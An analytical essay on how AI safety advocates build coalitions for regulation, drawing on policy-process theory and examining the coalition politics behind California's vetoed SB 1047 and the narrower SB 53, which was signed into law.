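# How AI safety advocates build coalitions and win support for regulation

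## The groups that want AI regulated, the groups that resist, and how coalitions work

Advocates of AI regulation seek laws that bind the companies building the most capable AI systems. They typically want companies to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to a public authority, and pay when their negligence causes harm. The European Union passed a general statute, the AI Act, in 2024, but the United States, where most of these companies are based, did not. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a survey funded by Google's charitable arm, found no federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models as of October 2025. This slightly overstates the gap, because general laws on fraud and consumer protection also cover AI products. State legislatures acted instead. Colorado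 passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and California passed about 17 narrower laws.

Safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, are nonprofits that worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system causes mass casualties or comparable damage. They are small, and few voters have heard of them. Consumer and civil rights groups work mostly on harms that already occur, such as biased hiring software, fraud and surveillance. Unions defend jobs, and performers' unions also defend members' control over the use of their voices and faces. Child-safety groups, many of them led by parents, concentrate on how chatbots and social media affect minors.

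Faith groups, from Catholic bishops to Southern Baptists, base their arguments on human dignity and the family, and they reach congregations that policy institutes don't. Populist conservatives, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, distrust large technology companies and fear what those companies will do to workers and children.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They do not act as a bloc, and one may support a bill that another pays to defeat. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many start-ups and object to rules that raise the cost of entering the market. Trade associations lobby for their member companies, which lets a company resist a bill without doing so under its own name. When such groups organise to stop, weaken or replace a proposed rule, they form a counter-coalition. Legislators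 write the bills and vote on them, and most have to consider the next election when they do.

### Veto points, preemption and election money

In the United States, advocates with a popular proposal cannot simply persuade the governing party, as they might in a parliamentary system. Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, follows the political scientist Terry Moe in contrasting the American system with two-party parliamentary systems, where the majority can pass its programme with little regard for the opposition. An American bill has to get through a committee, a vote in each chamber (Nebraska's legislature has only one) and the desk of a governor or president. If the governor or president vetoes it, the legislature usually needs two-thirds of each chamber to override. In the US Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Each stage is a veto point, where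 one actor can stop the bill, so the counter-coalition needs to win at only one of them. As an illustration, a bill with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five stages would become law about one time in three.

The same stages protect a law after it passes, because anyone who wants to repeal it must get through them all again. In Moe's parliamentary case, by contrast, the next government can repeal a law as easily as the last one passed it. But getting a law through these stages requires compromise. As Schlager summarises Moe, a single-minded group almost never has the power to enact what it wants and must often bargain even with adversaries, who use the negotiations to add conditions that cripple the policy.

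State AI laws also face the risk of federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. With floor preemption, Congress overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states can still demand more. In AI policy, a moratorium is a proposed federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years. A company that sells one model in fifty states has an ordinary commercial reason to want one set of rules. Advocates reply that preemption without strong federal rules removes the only rules there are.

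Groups can also influence regulation by funding super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections, provided it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It can influence a bill without mentioning it in advertisements, because a legislator who expects heavy spending against her has a reason to avoid the subject.

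### Allies by belief and allies by convenience

In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) list what a group can bring to a policy contest: legal authority to decide, public opinion, information, people who will turn out, money, and skilful leadership. Safety organisations have information, and some have generous donors, but they have few members to fill a hearing room and no legal authority. Because the movement is small and lacks most of these resources, it needs allies. Unions and churches have members, parents' groups have public sympathy, and friendly legislators have votes.

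Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, which dates from the 1980s, is the standard account of who joins whom in the study of public policy. Under his 1988 definition, which Schlager quotes, the members of an advocacy coalition must both share "a set of basic values, causal assumptions, and problem perceptions" and "show a non-trivial degree of coordinated activity over time". The definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which separate groups that act together on one measure are a coalition whether or not they share reasons.

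Sabatier sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are about such things as liberty, equality and the proper size of government; people acquire them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field, such as how serious its problems are and whether the state or the market should deal with them. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the wording of a rule or the conditions in one place. He expects people to seek allies who share their policy core beliefs, and to trade away secondary ones first. He gives the example of Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it remain divided but might agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

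A researcher who fears that AI could escape human control and a union official who fears for her members' wages disagree about the main problem, but they may want the same bill. In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined safety organisations in endorsing California's SB 1047. Political scientists call such an alliance a coalition of convenience. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes these alliances as pragmatic partnerships that form in response to a particular threat or opportunity and disband once they have, for example, halted a harmful policy, although some become more lasting. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, note that researchers have found both short-lived and durable coalitions, and suspect that part of the confusion arises because researchers have not asked whether fundamental or secondary interests were at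 stake.

AI policy is also young. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues distinguish mature policy fields from nascent ones, such as those that form around a disruptive technology. Sabatier built his framework to explain change over a decade or more among specialists who have known each other for years. We can't assume that people who first met through AI policy in 2023 will form the same fixed camps.

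How coalitions form also depends on the country. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) compared climate policy in nine countries. They found that the more majoritarian a country's institutions were, the more its organisations coordinated with others who shared their views, while cooperation was broader where institutions demand consensus. The United States fits neither type well. Its two parties compete for single-member districts, which should encourage organisations to work with those who share their views. But it also has so many veto points that, according to Sabatier, major change takes a supermajority, which gives a coalition reason to include people it disagrees with.

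Groups that want the same bill do not necessarily work together. Schlager argues that the framework does not explain why anyone would take on the work of organising when others will do it for them. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research on how people manage shared resources, she proposes that coalitions form more easily when they have few members, organising takes little effort or money, and people trust each other and expect to meet again. Sabatier replies partly by pointing to what he calls the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. Fear of such opponents makes an alliance seem worth the effort, but it also makes it harder to negotiate with them, which American institutions often require.

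Coalition members also differ in how freely they can change position. One of the framework's hypotheses is that leaders of groups organised around a cause have less room to do so than leaders of groups with a material interest. If that holds for AI, a company can drop its opposition as soon as an amendment exempts it, while a safety organisation has to justify giving up a central demand to its supporters.

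### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of alliances without shared beliefs, Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), is less flattering. Yandle, an economist, wrote it while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and competition agency. He had gone into government expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that companies did not always oppose costly rules and that some occasionally feared he and his colleagues would succeed in removing them. His name for the pattern comes from laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut the legal competition for a day.

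Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that durable social regulation evolves when "two distinctly different groups" both demand it. One group, the Baptists, supplies a public moral case. The other, the bootleggers, is much less visible. It expects to profit from the restriction and spends some of what it expects to gain on politics. Neither the moral case nor the money is enough alone. The bootleggers also care about details that may not interest the Baptists. For example, they would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking.

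Yandle's best illustration is the US Clean Air Act of 1977. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. The rule pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because it took away the advantage of cleaner western coal, while electricity customers paid for the scrubbers. But Yandle picked cases that fit his theory, and he does not count the regulations that lasted without a bootlegger's support. His theory is therefore more useful for asking who would profit from a particular bill than as a general law of politics.

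Regulatory capture is the older and simpler charge that an industry has shaped the regulation meant to restrain it. A captured regulator serves the industry and the public gets little, whereas in Yandle's alliance the Baptists can get something they want, as they did when the bars closed. In AI policy, the suspicion is that a frontier developer that already employs lawyers and safety testers will welcome a licensing rule that a start-up cannot afford, and that safety advocates will supply the moral argument for it. Whether this is fair depends on the bill's text. If its duties fall only on companies above high thresholds of computing power and revenue, the largest developers' small rivals bear none of the cost.

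However, Dean Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will in time cover much smaller firms, some of them unable to comply. Ball doubts that a central government regulator would work well. He proposes letting developers opt in to supervision by private bodies that the government authorises, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. That protection would appeal to companies that support regulation for their own gain, and it might also win over companies that would otherwise fight the scheme.

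### Why it matters who delivers the message

Most legislators and nearly all voters cannot judge a technical AI bill for themselves, so they look at who supports it. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker with only imperfect advice may do better to favour biased sources over neutral ones, even when their advice is no easier to get. One reason, which Myers (1998) gives in *When biased advice is a good thing*, is that an unexpected recommendation from an adviser with known leanings provides information that a neutral adviser cannot.

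An invented example shows the size of the effect. An observer gives a bill a 50% chance of being good. An ally of the bill's sponsors would endorse a good bill with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.8. For a sceptic of regulation, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. If the ally endorses the bill, Bayes' rule puts the observer's estimate at 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 53%. If the sceptic endorses it instead, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 86%. The table also shows the estimates when each declines to endorse, and adds a sceptic who would gain privately from the bill.

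| Endorser (invented) | Endorses a good bill | Endorses a bad bill | Estimate after endorsement | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Sceptic | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| Sceptic with a stake | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 47% |

An endorsement's effect on the observer depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.125 for the ally and 6 for the sceptic. Sixteen allies, each judging independently, would be needed to move the observer further than the one sceptic does, and allies who read the same papers and share the same donors do not judge independently. But an ally who refuses to endorse does more damage than a sceptic who refuses, because everyone expected the sceptic to refuse. A coalition therefore needs to maintain its allies' support while it seeks endorsements from sceptics.

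The last row is relevant to the bootleggers. An endorsement against interest, meaning support from someone whose interests or known views would favor opposing the bill, persuades only while that conflict is real. Once an amendment gives the company a benefit, its support is weaker evidence that the bill is good. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the endorser's leanings, which is plausible for a committee chair but doubtful for most voters.

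Bias can help an expert adviser only up to a point. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Some increase in the informed adviser's bias can lead the leader to drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser. A legislator may similarly stop listening to an expert whose politics seem too far from her own, whatever the expert knows.

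Advocates who face that problem look for an intermediary the audience already trusts, who can deliver the message more credibly than they could. Brendan Steinhauser, an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement who later ran campaigns for Republican members of Congress, founded a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI in 2025. A Republican voter in Texas has more reason to listen to him than to a machine-learning researcher from San Francisco. The nonprofit's first advertisements warned about advanced AI in different terms for different political audiences.

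## How a broad coalition passed California's SB 1047 and lost to a veto

A year before Steinhauser founded his nonprofit, AI safety organisations tried to get a binding law passed in California, and students, actors and Elon Musk publicly supported it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

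### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, place the covered models just beyond that year's leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

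The bill covered only "critical harm." The term meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

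Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. It had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check its compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue them. They could not punish employees who reported violations. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

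The bill's standard throughout was "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus point out that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, already demands this of AI developers, so they think the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. But tort cases usually begin after someone has been harmed, while SB 1047 would have let the state sue a company for refusing to test its model, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

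### Three sponsors with different aims

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are the outside organisations that propose a bill and campaign for it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an account of their campaign soon after the veto. He supported the bill and used anonymous supporters as sources, so his account is good evidence of how the coalition saw itself but weaker evidence about its opponents.

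The Center for AI Safety, founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and probably supplied much of the technical expertise. Encode Justice, a youth organisation started by teenagers, wanted young people to have a say in how AI develops. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared, contributed CalCompute. This was a plan for a public computing cluster where academics and others could train useful models without first raising money from investors. Alexander knows only that someone "made some kind of deal" to put the two wish lists into one bill.

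The deal favoured the safety organisations. The safety duties would have bound developers directly, while the CalCompute clause would only have set up a consortium to draft a framework for the cluster, with a report due by 2026, and only if the legislature funded it in a budget. Economic Security would have gained a plan and a place in state law, but no computers. The clause let the safety organisations win a progressive partner while conceding little, and it helped them answer critics who said the bill served only large companies.

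### What each endorser added

Opponents presented the bill as an attempt by overbearing Democrats to crush progress. Musk was the supporter best placed to rebut that, because he was well known for disliking such Democrats. The bill would also have bound his own company, xAI, once it trained a large enough model. However, his endorsement was less surprising than it looked, because he had worried about AI for years and Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser. People who knew this had less reason to revise their opinion of the bill than people who knew Musk only as an enemy of regulation. He may simply have wanted safer AI, but the bill would also have applied to xAI's larger competitors.

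Opponents also looked for signs that Hendrycks had a hidden interest in the bill. He held equity in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, and a law requiring yearly audits could plausibly bring such companies business. He gave up the stake and says he also turned down $20 million in xAI equity.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had more influence with politicians than any safety organisation. Its letter to Newsom concerned AI that copies performers' voices and takes their jobs, and SB 1047 dealt with neither. Alexander infers that the union would have backed almost any bill against AI. Some performers did care about the bill's subject. Alexander names the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a long-time member of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and Adam McKay, who directed a film about people ignoring an approaching comet. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of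 the union to the campaign. According to Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, some of these members dismissed the possibility of catastrophe but supported the bill anyway.

A governor can learn from an actor's signature who will be pleased or angry with his decision, but almost nothing about whether the bill would work. The performers who supported SB 1047 could therefore make a veto politically riskier and bring the bill to the attention of people who never read about AI policy, but they could not answer a technical objection.

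Anthropic trained frontier models and would have had to comply with the bill, so its opinion mattered to legislators who feared that compliance would be impossible. It withheld support from the earlier version and asked for changes. In June, a California State Assembly committee analysis still included a new Frontier Model Division to oversee the law. In August, Wiener removed the division and the penalties for perjury, and lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. This was weaker evidence for the bill than support for the original version would have been, because Anthropic had helped to shape what it was endorsing. The company also warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away, which was a reason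 to want a law soon.

Scientists disagreed about the bill, so legislators who could not judge it themselves had no scientific consensus to follow. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, who worked for Meta, opposed it.

### The counter-coalition

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. So did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and trade associations including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Alexander describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as dishonest and as the most public and confrontational, but suspects that other opponents had more influence with the governor.

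Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and eight other California Democrats in the House opposed the bill. Alexander explains Pelosi's opposition by noting that she represents San Francisco and has friends and donors among technology investors. He also repeats rumours about her private motives but offers no evidence for them. Her opposition helped the bill's opponents in roughly the way Musk's support helped its sponsors. A Democratic governor who vetoed a Democratic senator's bill could now point to senior members of his own party who agreed with him.

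Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI", was the opponents' trusted intermediary. In an op-ed in *Fortune*, she argued that the bill's "kill switch" would in effect destroy open-source AI. Pelosi and the other members of Congress relied on her article, and Pelosi called her California's top AI academic. According to an article that Alexander quotes, Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Neither Pelosi nor the other members mentioned this. If the governor treated Li, Pelosi and the congressional letter as separate judgements, he counted the same argument more than once.

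The final text contradicts Li on the kill switch. The duty to shut down applied only to training and to models and copies "controlled by a developer", and a developer does not control a copy that someone else has downloaded. Legislators had narrowed this duty after open-source developers objected to an earlier draft.

### The case against the bill

The open-source objection does not depend on the kill switch, though. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can change them, and the bill's definition of a modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A developer had to test for the risks of such changes and take reasonable care that modified copies would not enable a critical harm. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive modification, a cautious lawyer may advise the company not to publish at all. Small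 companies and academics would then lose the free models they build on, even though most of these users had no duties under the bill. LeCun said the bill would kill open-source AI.

The campaign replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish any covered model after testing it and reaching a reasonable judgement about the risk. How reassuring this is depends on what future models can do. If a model with its safeguards removed could help someone build a biological weapon, the law is meant to stop its release. If it could not, the developer should pass the test, but would still carry some legal risk for giving away a product that earns it little.

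Opponents also argued that the state should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Newsom adopted this argument in his veto message, which Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* quotes. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates "in high-risk environments" and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Under the bill, a model that drafts emails would have faced the same duties as an equally large model that helps run a power grid.

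Alexander illustrates the alternative with a law firm that adapts OpenAI's model for paralegal work and takes on most of the responsibility for safety. He replies that this cannot work when the user is a terrorist group, which will not comply with Californian regulations, so the law can reach only the company that trained the model. Both arguments are right, but about different harms. Regulating use makes sense for an employer with biased hiring software, because the employer can be found and has a reason to obey the law. SB 1047 was mostly concerned with people who are hard to find and have no reason to obey it.

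Some critics thought the bill's premise was alarmist. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to commit the kinds of attack the bill described, and that the question was whether large models would make them easier. Other critics accepted that the danger might be real but thought it was too early for a law. They said AI safety had few settled practices, so a law would fix the field's methods before they had matured and make companies liable for breaching standards that did not exist. They also warned that states would create overlapping rules on a national security matter that belonged to the federal government, and said the bill did nothing about disinformation, discrimination or lost jobs. Supporters answered that other bills could deal with other risks.

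### Was it a plot by the large laboratories?

Many opponents said that the largest AI companies were secretly behind the bill because they wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford. But three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, fought it. Under the bill, a start-up also had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one, and CalCompute was meant to help newcomers. Alexander concludes that the three companies' opposition proved the theory "exactly wrong", and says he saw none of its proponents withdraw it.

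It does rule out a joint plot, but xAI and Anthropic could still have had self-interested reasons to favour the bill. Most leading developers had already promised to test their models, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company that intends to keep such a promise gains when the law makes its competitors keep it too. Yandle would call this a bootlegger's motive, but here the bootlegger and the Baptist want the same thing, and it is hard to see what the public would lose. The suspicion would be more serious if the bill had let a favoured company choose the auditors or write the tests, but its main provisions include nothing of that kind.

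### The votes and the veto

Secondary accounts disagree slightly about the final votes. Alexander gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists every member's vote by name, records 48–16 in the Assembly. The other figures below come from the legislative history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

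| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Three Senate committees had also approved the bill in April and May with no votes against. Opponents therefore lost nine recorded votes in a row, but the governor's veto was enough to stop the bill.

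Opposition grew over the summer even as Wiener weakened the bill. In the Senate, ayes fell by only two between May and August while noes rose by eight, so most of the new opposition probably came from senators who had not voted the first time. In the Assembly, two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill and seven Democrats voted against it. Overriding the veto required 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override the veto.

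According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he was also concerned about the burden on California's AI companies. He announced that he would work with experts on a better approach, and Li was the first adviser he named.

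Alexander does not believe Newsom's veto message. He says nobody in the debate wanted stricter rules for small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to companies rich enough to comply, and supporters had provided those guarantees. Newsom then cited the bill's narrow scope as a reason for the veto.

The bill's drafting history gives Newsom's criticism more substance than Alexander allows. An early version, described in a California State Senate committee analysis, defined the models it covered by what one could reasonably expect of them as well as by computing power. The final version dropped the test of reasonable expectation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost. If training became cheaper, as it tends to, a developer could eventually have built a dangerous model for $90 million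 without being subject to the bill's requirements. Newsom was right that the bill had a gap, but closing it would have meant regulating many more companies, and he did not propose a law that would do so.

Newsom's two complaints, that the bill covered too few models and that it burdened trivial uses of large ones, are consistent if he sincerely believed in regulating how models are used. Alexander prefers the explanation that Newsom owed favours to wealthy opponents of the bill. He points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who helped organise the industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to that effort. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander thinks something similar is true of two other investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. These ties show that opponents had access to the governor, but not that he changed his mind for them, and Alexander cites no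 document or named witness saying that he did.

Newsom would have known that AI companies mattered to California without hearing it from a donor. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a *Forbes* list were based there. They meant that the state could set standards for the world, but a governor could also take the number as a warning about how much he had to lose. Sincere doubt, gratitude to donors and fear for the state's economy could each explain the veto, so we can't tell from the veto alone how much each one counted.

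### What share prices showed

If SB 1047 threatened to devastate the AI industry, AI shares should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. Alexander looked at Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft on the next trading day. They rose by about 0.5% on average, about the same as the Nasdaq index.

Prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before the veto, so share prices should already have included about a third of any loss investors expected from it. The veto should have reversed that drop. If the law would have destroyed 30% of a company's value, the company's shares should have risen by about 10%, but no such jump occurred. Alexander cites Uber as a precedent for a visible jump, saying its shares rose 35% when California's voters reversed a state law on gig workers.

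The comparison therefore counts against the most extreme predictions but says much less about moderate costs. If a 1% rise would have been indistinguishable from the day's ordinary price movements, the method would have missed any damage below 3%, which is a lot of money for companies of this size. The four companies also earn most of their revenue from things that SB 1047 did not regulate, whereas the gig-work law affected Uber's core business. OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups that investors said they were defending had no publicly traded shares. Alexander argues that damage to start-ups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, but they are only some of its customers. Investors may also have expected California to pass a similar law later, in which case the veto removed less of the threat than the calculation assumes.

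### Whether to ally with critics of technology

After the veto, some supporters warned that the industry had rejected the best deal it would ever get, a modest bill written by people friendly to Silicon Valley, and that the industry's enemies would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction from AI should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that would address the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation as well as the risks covered by SB 1047.

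Ball, who later proposed private regulators, urged safety advocates not to ally with unions and general critics of technology. He considered the safety movement a friend of technological progress, mostly pro-science and sceptical of heavy state intervention. He saw the actors who backed SB 1047 as an example of the allies such a coalition would attract, people who would support anything that "hurts AI". He conceded that the strategy might succeed, given public feeling about AI, and called it the easier path, but he thought it would turn safety into the anti-AI cause its opponents had always said it was. He proposed splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and thought that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

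Alexander answered that allies need not agree on everything, since the United States had fought alongside socialists against the Nazis and kept its own economic system. He had also come to think that the left could be an ally. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* had covered the bill sympathetically, and the editor of *Current Affairs*, also a socialist magazine, wrote that he had stopped regarding claims about AI's power as hype. Alexander thought the fight over the bill had helped. The left had long suspected safety advocates of exaggerating AI's power to promote the industry's products, and now saw them oppose large technology companies. He acknowledged that the *Jacobin* writer was an effective altruist, which makes the article weak evidence of what other socialists thought.

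His main objection to Ball's plan was that the supporters had already compromised by weakening the bill repeatedly. In his view, the large companies had ignored those concessions and misrepresented the bill's text. He wrote that if some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill, Ball should show that the group exists.

The August amendments are the best evidence on this point, and they somewhat support Alexander's view. They won over Anthropic, while OpenAI, Meta and Google remained opposed. But the concessions all concerned a single large bill that combined audits, legal liability and a new state board, whereas Ball was proposing to separate those parts. Nobody had yet asked the opponents whether they would oppose a bill that only required companies to publish their safety plans. The actors' support had not prevented the veto either, although it may have made Newsom more eager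 to show that he took AI seriously.

Alexander's suggestion to compare the deals each side offers and take the better one makes the choice sound easier to reverse than it is. Advocates can try a narrow bill for a year and abandon it if the companies still refuse. But after a year of campaigning beside people who simply dislike AI, they would find it harder to persuade Ball and those who think like him that they want only to make the technology safe.

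## How SB 53 became law with a narrower text and an expert report

In 2025, Wiener tried a smaller bill about transparency, roughly as Ball had recommended. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and its plan for CalCompute, but it did not forbid the release of any model and created no new liability for harm. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

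### Why Newsom listened to his own experts

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models when he vetoed SB 1047. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, their task was to propose workable rules based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June.

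The group endorsed no particular bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted its main recommendations when it analysed SB 53. The group said developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them, because they know the most. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer, as a cautionary example. It also recommended that developers be required to report serious incidents and that users be able to do so voluntarily. The group wanted independent evaluation too, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that most of this matched what Newsom had just vetoed. The main omission was legal liability, which the group barely discussed.

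Advocates had told Newsom much the same in 2024, but everyone expected them to. Li was like the sceptic in the earlier invented example, whose endorsement outweighs those of many allies. The comparison is imperfect, because Li co-led the report with two others and it did not endorse SB 53. But opponents could no longer easily cite her against any regulation of frontier models.

The report also met a condition from Newsom's veto message, which said that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Because Newsom had commissioned the report, he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it, and he could present signing one as his own policy rather than a reversal. He may have wanted some law all along, and the report may have given him a safe way to sign one.

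Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 explain only part of his decision. SB 53 leaves the same gap for smaller models that he had criticised, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, identified these as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. However, SB 53 does address Newsom's other complaint, about "stringent standards" for basic functions, because it sets no standards that a model must pass. This suggests he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how many models they covered.

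### What changed between July and September

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the bill that Wiener introduced in February as largely about protecting whistleblowers. The Senate passed it 37–0. On 8 July, three weeks after the report, Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill, which the Assembly's privacy committee approved 10–0. Two rounds of amendments then weakened it. The first was in the appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret and released the bill on 29 August, and the second was on the Assembly floor on 5 September.

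The signed law requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold have lighter duties.

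| Provision | Text of July 2025 | Signed law | Who is known to have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation | Unknown |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None | Unknown |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Unknown |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and others | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | AI companies, according to a sponsor |
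| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million | Unknown |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Unknown |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | Unknown |

The whistleblower clause is the only one for which a participant has described the request. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if the law protected insiders who revealed proprietary information. Gandhi had some sympathy with the companies because he thought some people would abuse the protection if it covered too many. The article does not name the companies.

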